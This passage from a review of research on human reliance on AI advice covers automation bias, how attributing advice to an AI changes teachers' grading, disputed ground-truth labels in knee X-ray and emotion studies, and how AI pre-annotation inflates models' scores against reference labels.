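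The extra overrides didn't make people more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences weren't significant. The AI was right only slightly more than half the time, so even random extra overrides would barely have changed accuracy. The ratio of justified to mistaken overrides is stronger evidence, and neither kind of explanation improved it. People had found a reason to distrust the AI in general, but that didn't help them identify which recommendations were wrong.

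The explanations changed which professors people mislabelled. Without explanations, people mislabelled female professors as teachers 41.3% of the time and male professors 21.9% of the time. Highlighting gendered words cut this difference from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, partly because people mislabelled more of the men. Highlighting job-related words increased the difference, even though the AI with these highlights seemed fairer. Measuring only overall agreement and accuracy would miss these changes.

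### The name on the advice

People may also respond differently to identical advice depending on whether they think it came from an AI or a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some believed a colleague had given the grade, and the rest believed an AI had.

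A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. Goulas and colleagues then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one:

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points away | 1.58 points away |
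| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points away | 1.81 points away |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the correction they made to grades attributed to a colleague. When the grade was too lenient, the attribution made no significant difference.

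The second result is much less precise than the first. Its confidence interval, −0.63 to 0.41 points, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. The paper reports a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases in a combined analysis, but the size of that difference is uncertain. Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the suggestion was too generous, whatever its source, so the direction of the error seems to have mattered more than the source.

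In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people interpret strictness from an AI as competence. This claim has less support than the main result. Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers' opinion of the grader's ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh grades, and they take this to mean that the AI label raised that opinion. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify having followed it.

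Labelling guidance as coming from an AI may affect some people more than others. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from an AI, those with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. General trust in humans made no such difference among people who believed the guidance came from humans. This fits the finding that people who like AI accept more of its errors, although a questionnaire about AI and one about trust in people aren't directly comparable.

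Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't always change how much it persuades people. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most people believed the label. These messages were attempts to persuade, whereas the Greek teachers saw only a grade. People may pay less attention to the source when they have an argument to judge, but neither experiment compared advice with and without reasons.

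## What if the ground truth is wrong or disputed?

Baltay and colleagues scored the same answers against two sets of expert labels. The AI improved accuracy significantly when measured against the first set, but not the second. The personality trait most closely linked to accuracy also differed between the two sets. Faulty reference labels can make good judgement look like automation bias, or hide real automation bias.

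### One set of answers, two sets of labels

In the knee X-ray study, 51 high-school students decided whether each of 50 knees showed osteoarthritis, once without AI and once with it. The first set of labels came from the public repository that supplied the images, and listed 25 knees as healthy and 25 as diseased. The AI was trained on other images from the same repository. The researchers chose the 50 X-rays so that the AI would match 35 labels, miss eight diseased knees and label seven healthy knees as diseased. By the repository's labels, the students were right 60.4% of the time without AI and 65.3% with it (odds ratio 1.23, p = 0.002).

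An early look at the data showed that the repository labels, the students' collective answers and the AI's predictions often conflicted on certain images. Baltay and colleagues therefore had their expert panel grade all 50 again. The panel judged almost half of the knees to be doubtful, a grade between healthy and diseased:

| Repository label | Panel: healthy | Panel: doubtful | Panel: diseased |
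|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (25) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Diseased (25) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The main analysis left out the 23 doubtful knees. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, which was not a significant difference (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.45, p = 0.178).

This comparison is weaker evidence against the AI's benefit than it looks. The confidence interval for the second result includes the first result, and 27 images provide less information than 50. Two other tests of the panel-scored answers were just significant (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046). Balanced accuracy, which gives diseased and healthy knees equal weight, rose from 76.4% to 81.0%. This gain is nearly as large as the one measured with the repository labels, although only six of the knees were healthy.

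A better test keeps all 50 images and changes only their labels. The AI made almost no difference when the doubtful knees were counted as healthy (odds ratio 1.02), and no significant difference when they were counted as diseased (odds ratio 1.11). The AI's benefit seems to depend mostly on how the doubtful knees are labelled. On the 27 clear images, the AI gave no significant benefit even with the repository labels (odds ratio 1.14, p = 0.087).

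### What the AI taught the students about doubtful knees

The students changed 243 of their 2,550 answers after seeing the AI's output. Of these changes, 142 were on the doubtful knees, where 116 moved to the repository's label and 26 away from it.

We can also estimate from the published figures how often the students' answers matched the repository's labels on those 23 images. The rate was just under 44% at first, which is worse than tossing a coin, and about 51% after they saw the AI's output. The AI may have helped them notice faint signs of disease. It may also have passed on the repository's threshold between healthy and diseased, which it had learned in training. A student who adopts that threshold will score better on the repository's labels without necessarily getting better at recognising osteoarthritis.

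Baltay and colleagues looked for signs that the AI had copied the repository's mistakes and found none. The AI matched the repository on 17 of the 28 images (61%) where the panel disagreed with the repository, and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). But the researchers chose the images to give the AI a fixed mix of errors, so this sample can't show whether the AI shares the repository's mistakes in general.

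### The agreement gap changes sign

The study doesn't report the agreement gap, but its reliance figures are enough to calculate it:

| Images and labels | Agreed with the AI | Agreed with the reference | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, repository | 66.5% | 65.3% | +1 |
| 27 clear images, repository | 74.2% | 77.3% | −3 |
| 27 clear images, panel | 74.2% | 80.9% | −7 |
| All 50, panel, doubtful counted as healthy | 66.5% | 68.7% | −2 |
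| All 50, panel, doubtful counted as diseased | 66.5% | 64.7% | +2 |

The gap changes sign between the first two rows, although both use the same labels. Students seem slightly too close to the AI until the ambiguous images are dropped, and then they seem closer to the truth. On the 23 ambiguous images alone, the gap measured with the repository labels was about +6 points.

Relabelling then changes the gap on the clear images from −3 to −7. The panel changed only five of these labels, all from healthy to diseased. The AI had classified three of these images as diseased, so 101 answers that had counted as over-reliance became correct. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 answers that had counted as correct became over-reliance. A wrong label can therefore make correct answers look like over-reliance, or hide over-reliance that did occur.

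The kind of AI mistake that students seem to accept also depends on how the doubtful knees are handled. On the 27 clear images, every case of over-reliance was a missed disease, because the AI raised no false alarms on them. Counting the doubtful knees as healthy gives 354 cases of over-reliance, 247 of which are false alarms, while counting them as diseased gives 533 cases, all of them missed disease. A researcher could report any of these results as a fact about how people use AI, even though they differ only in how the ambiguous images are treated.

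If we assume that students who changed an answer always switched to the AI's, seeing its output raised the gap by a similar amount in all three comparisons: about 5 points on all 50 images by the repository labels, about 5 on the 27 clear images by the same labels, and about 6 on the clear images by the panel's labels. The AI's output therefore moved students towards its errors by about the same amount each time, even though the final gap was positive in one comparison and negative in the other two.

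### Is the panel any better?

The panel was not necessarily right when it disagreed with the repository. Before their meeting, the three readers agreed only modestly on whether a knee was healthy or diseased, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38. Their grades were within one step of each other 84% of the time, but one step is often the difference between healthy and doubtful. After the meeting, images that had received the same set of individual grades sometimes ended up with different final grades.

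The panel's grades were also higher on average than the repository's (1.43 against 1.22). The repository may have missed some disease, or these three readers may have been more inclined to diagnose it. The panel moved five knees from healthy to diseased and none the other way, but this imbalance could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The choice of images also made the imbalance more likely, because all 25 healthy knees were near the borderline, while ten of the diseased ones were too severe for a small difference in strictness to change the diagnosis.

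Baltay and colleagues accept this and call their panel a competing expert reference rather than a proven improvement. The study is good evidence that its conclusions depend on the labels, but it can't establish which conclusions are right.

### A personality finding that reversed

The researchers also measured five personality traits and gave the students a reasoning test. These are the two traits most strongly associated with accuracy, with p-values adjusted for the six tests:

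| Trait | By repository labels | By the panel's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Odds ratio 0.89 (p = 0.016) | Odds ratio 1.13 (p = 0.237) |
| Neuroticism | Odds ratio 0.94 (p = 0.294) | Odds ratio 1.18 (p = 0.090) |

Extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the repository labels, but if anything slightly more accurate when scored against the panel's. With the panel's labels, the trait most strongly associated with accuracy was neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. That association was also in the opposite direction from the one found with the repository labels, but it wasn't significant after the adjustment.

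Some of this instability could arise because some students said "diseased" more readily than others. A student who called every knee diseased would score 50% by the repository labels and 78% on the panel's clear images. Any trait that made students more likely to say "diseased" would therefore look more useful under the panel's labels, even if it had nothing to do with skill.

Under the panel's labels, more neurotic students accepted fewer of the AI's errors (adjusted p = 0.028), but this seems to be weak evidence that anxious people check the AI more carefully. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and neuroticism correlated more strongly with accuracy without AI (0.31) than with it (0.14). Its link with accuracy also did not differ significantly between the sessions (p = 0.828). Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality from these results, which seems right for a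 study of 51 students. The reasoning scores were unusable because many students apparently didn't understand the test's format.

### When people prefer the AI's label without knowing it

Emotion labels raise a similar problem, since there may be no correct answer for an expert to find. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's emotion labels with the human reference labels in three well-known datasets. They took 500 texts from each dataset, some of which GPT-4 refused to label, and kept the 990 on which the two sets of labels differed. These were about two-thirds of the texts GPT-4 had labelled.

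Fifty-nine evaluators saw each text with both sets of labels, in random order and with no indication of where either came from. They preferred GPT-4's labels 62% of the time overall and more than 58% of the time in each of the three datasets. Of the 59 evaluators, 53 chose GPT-4's labels more often than the human ones. Evaluators rated 24.3% of the human labels as inaccurate, compared with 15.1% of GPT-4's.

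The evaluators didn't know which labels came from an AI, so deference to AI can't explain their preference. Yet scoring their choices against the human labels would give an agreement gap of 24 points on the disputed texts (62 minus 38), so a large gap can evidently arise without automation bias. Including the texts with identical labels would reduce the gap to about 16 points, close to the gap of nearly 15 in the news workers' unaided answers.

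This doesn't establish that GPT-4 was right, because evaluators often disagreed with one another. When three of them rated the same text and felt confident about its emotion, all three preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time. If each had picked GPT-4 with 62% probability regardless of the text, all three would be expected to agree about 29% of the time. So the evaluators shared some judgement about particular texts, but not much.

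In one of the datasets, people describe their own experiences, and the reference label is the emotion the writer set out to describe. Blind evaluators still preferred GPT-4's label about 61% of the time. GPT-4 often chose sadness where the reference label was anger, and a reader might well find sadness the more natural interpretation. But the writer is in a better position to know what they felt, so the evaluators may have agreed with GPT-4 because both made the same reasonable mistake.

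### How common are wrong labels?

Some labels are plainly wrong. In one example, a passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original annotators marked the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels by having several language models relabel 640 items from four datasets on factual consistency. Whenever the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item again without seeing either answer. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The models had disputed 18% to 39% of the labels, so many of their objections were mistaken too. The models' confidence helped show which objections were right, since the original label was wrong in more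 than two-thirds of the disputes where they were over 95% confident.

Label errors can seriously distort a study of over-reliance. Suppose an AI disagrees with the reference on 20 of 100 items, and on 10 of those the AI is right and the reference is wrong. An annotator who accepts the AI's answer on those 10 and rejects it on the other 10 has made no mistakes, but would appear to have accepted half of the AI's errors.

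The method could only raise the models' scores, because the experts rechecked just the labels that differed from the models' predictions. They did not recheck any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators. In the knee study, the panel regraded every image and found errors both where the AI's grade differed from the repository's label and where the two matched, including two diseased knees that both had marked healthy.

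### How AI suggestions change the reference labels

In the cases so far, the reference labels may have been wrong, but the AI under study had not influenced the people who made them. In pre-annotation, the AI influences people by suggesting labels for them to correct, and the corrected labels may later become the ground truth for testing the same AI.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 online annotators to measure how much difference this makes. The main task used 200 quotes from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccines. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as the influence of employers or mistrust of the vaccine, and could give a quote several labels or none. A label became part of the reference if at least three of five annotators chose it.

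One group of annotators worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, without explanations, in one of three formats: a plain list, the same list described as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
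| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's labels that are in the reference with the share of the reference labels that the model found. GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests. Its score rose because the people who made the reference had seen those labels. A Llama model's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when its suggestions shaped the reference labels.

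Requiring a majority of five annotators did not protect the labels from GPT-4's influence, because all five had seen the same suggestions. Unaided annotators found only 4 quotes in which New Yorkers said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while annotators shown GPT-4's list found 19. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident that they understood the task. They spent between 66 and 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 for those without suggestions, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also did no worse on the questions that tested basic understanding, so simple inattention doesn't seem to explain why they accepted so many labels.

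Suggestions leave fewer items on which the AI differs from the reference, so the more a reference depends on the AI under test, the less useful the agreement gap is for detecting over-reliance on that AI. If the reference is just a copy of the AI's labels, the gap is zero for everyone, including annotators who accept whatever the AI says.

### Are the assisted labels worse?

Schroeder and colleagues can't say which set of labels was better, since nobody compared them blind. A much older experiment did make that comparison. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five trained students at MIT produced three sets of reference labels for the same 360 sentences. For one set, a student labelled each sentence from scratch and another student corrected it. For the other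 two, students corrected the output of a parser called Turbo or one called RBG, without being told where it came from. The researchers then scored both parsers against each set:

| How students made the reference | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Correcting Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Correcting RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on labels made from scratch, but each beat the other by several points on labels made from its own output. A company comparing them could find either one better, depending on which parser's output its annotators had started from. Each parser also scored higher on labels made from the other's output than on labels made from scratch, because the two parsers' outputs shared some patterns that the students left unchanged.

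For each sentence, a student who had not worked on it then ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. These judges preferred the labels made from scratch in 57% to 64% of the disagreements. The parsers had made the labels worse, mainly through mistakes that only one parser made. When both parsers gave the same answer and the reviewer accepted it, the judges showed little or no preference for the human alternative (52% to 58%).

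These parsers got nearly one word in five wrong, so it was risky to start by correcting their output. Suggestions from today's stronger language models may do less harm and could well improve the labels. The emotion study found that blind evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to those of human annotators. But even a better model's score will still be too high if its own suggestions shaped the reference labels.

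### Correcting what people missed

A serious argument for letting an AI influence the labels is that people get tired and overlook things that a suggestion can help them notice. On this view, some of the extra labels in the COVID-19 study marked things that unaided annotators should have noticed.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this from the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators there had labelled short sentences for what they reveal about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian, and experts later relabelled a selection of them. For eight of the nine labels, the original annotators were right more than 90% of the times they applied the label. But for most labels, they missed many of the sentences that deserved it, often about half. For example, they missed the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a language model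 had correctly marked as something a vegetarian would say.

The true rate of omissions in the whole collection is probably lower. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the model and the annotators had disagreed on them. They had also since rewritten the guidelines, so some of the "omissions" were correct under the old rules. The models also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mother.

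Gao and colleagues showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own first judgement, but AI can still influence the labels through the new guidelines. A language model helped draft these by summarising patterns in the old labels, and experts reviewed its summaries. A rule that came from a model's summary could still favour models, even if annotators never see a suggested label.

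An AI can also influence the reference labels by limiting which ones annotators can choose. In a second experiment, Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 remove unlikely emotions from a list of 30 before annotators saw it. Annotators then took about 17 seconds per text instead of 25. The shortened lists included 90% of the labels that other people had chosen from the full list, so even careful annotators could not choose the other 10%.

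Automatic correction doesn't reliably improve labels either. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes a small test in which a language model revised suspicious emotion labels in three datasets. Models trained on the revised labels showed only small, mixed changes in performance, but at most 31 items were changed in any dataset, so large effects were unlikely.

### What blind relabelling can settle

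The most direct way to find out who was right is to have new people label the disputed items without seeing the AI's answer or the original label. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) did this for a task in which judges decided whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. Judges who worked from scratch matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time, compared with 72% for judges who saw its label first. The two groups worked on different topics, which may account for some of the difference.

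Anchoring may not explain all of the rise from 56% to 72%, because seeing GPT-4o's label could also have prevented some mistakes. When another person relabelled 537 of the disagreements from scratch, that person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Where the original judge had also worked from scratch, the person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the judge 31% of the time. Some of the original judges had overlooked the evidence. For example, one judge answered "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages as 19.

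However, the new judge was only one person, and agreed with neither side in nearly a fifth of these cases. GPT-4o also made mistakes, sometimes labelling a passage "partial support" when it was on the right subject but didn't back up the sentence at all.

A second language model can't replace a new human judge. Thakur and colleagues also gave the disagreements to a Llama model, which agreed with GPT-4o much more consistently than the human did (Cohen's kappa 0.60 against 0.29 on the from-scratch judgements). This doesn't show whether the Llama model was more accurate than the human or whether the two models share the same tendencies, as the two parsers did.

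To measure label error fairly, researchers should include items on which the AI and the reference agree, since both may be wrong. Several people should judge each item, so that split votes can reveal ambiguous items. Researchers can then report results with and without these items, as Baltay and colleagues did. They should also decide how to treat ambiguous items before seeing which choice favours the AI.

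Blind relabelling works best when the judges can see the evidence they need, such as when they check whether a passage states someone's age. It can't determine what a writer privately felt. If experts remain divided over an ambiguous knee X-ray, collecting more votes will show how divided they are, but not whether the knee is diseased.

Having new readers judge a disputed news snippet can't show why someone agreed with the AI. Even if the new readers side with the AI, researchers still need unaided answers and a comparison group to find out whether the AI's explanation changed anyone's mind.
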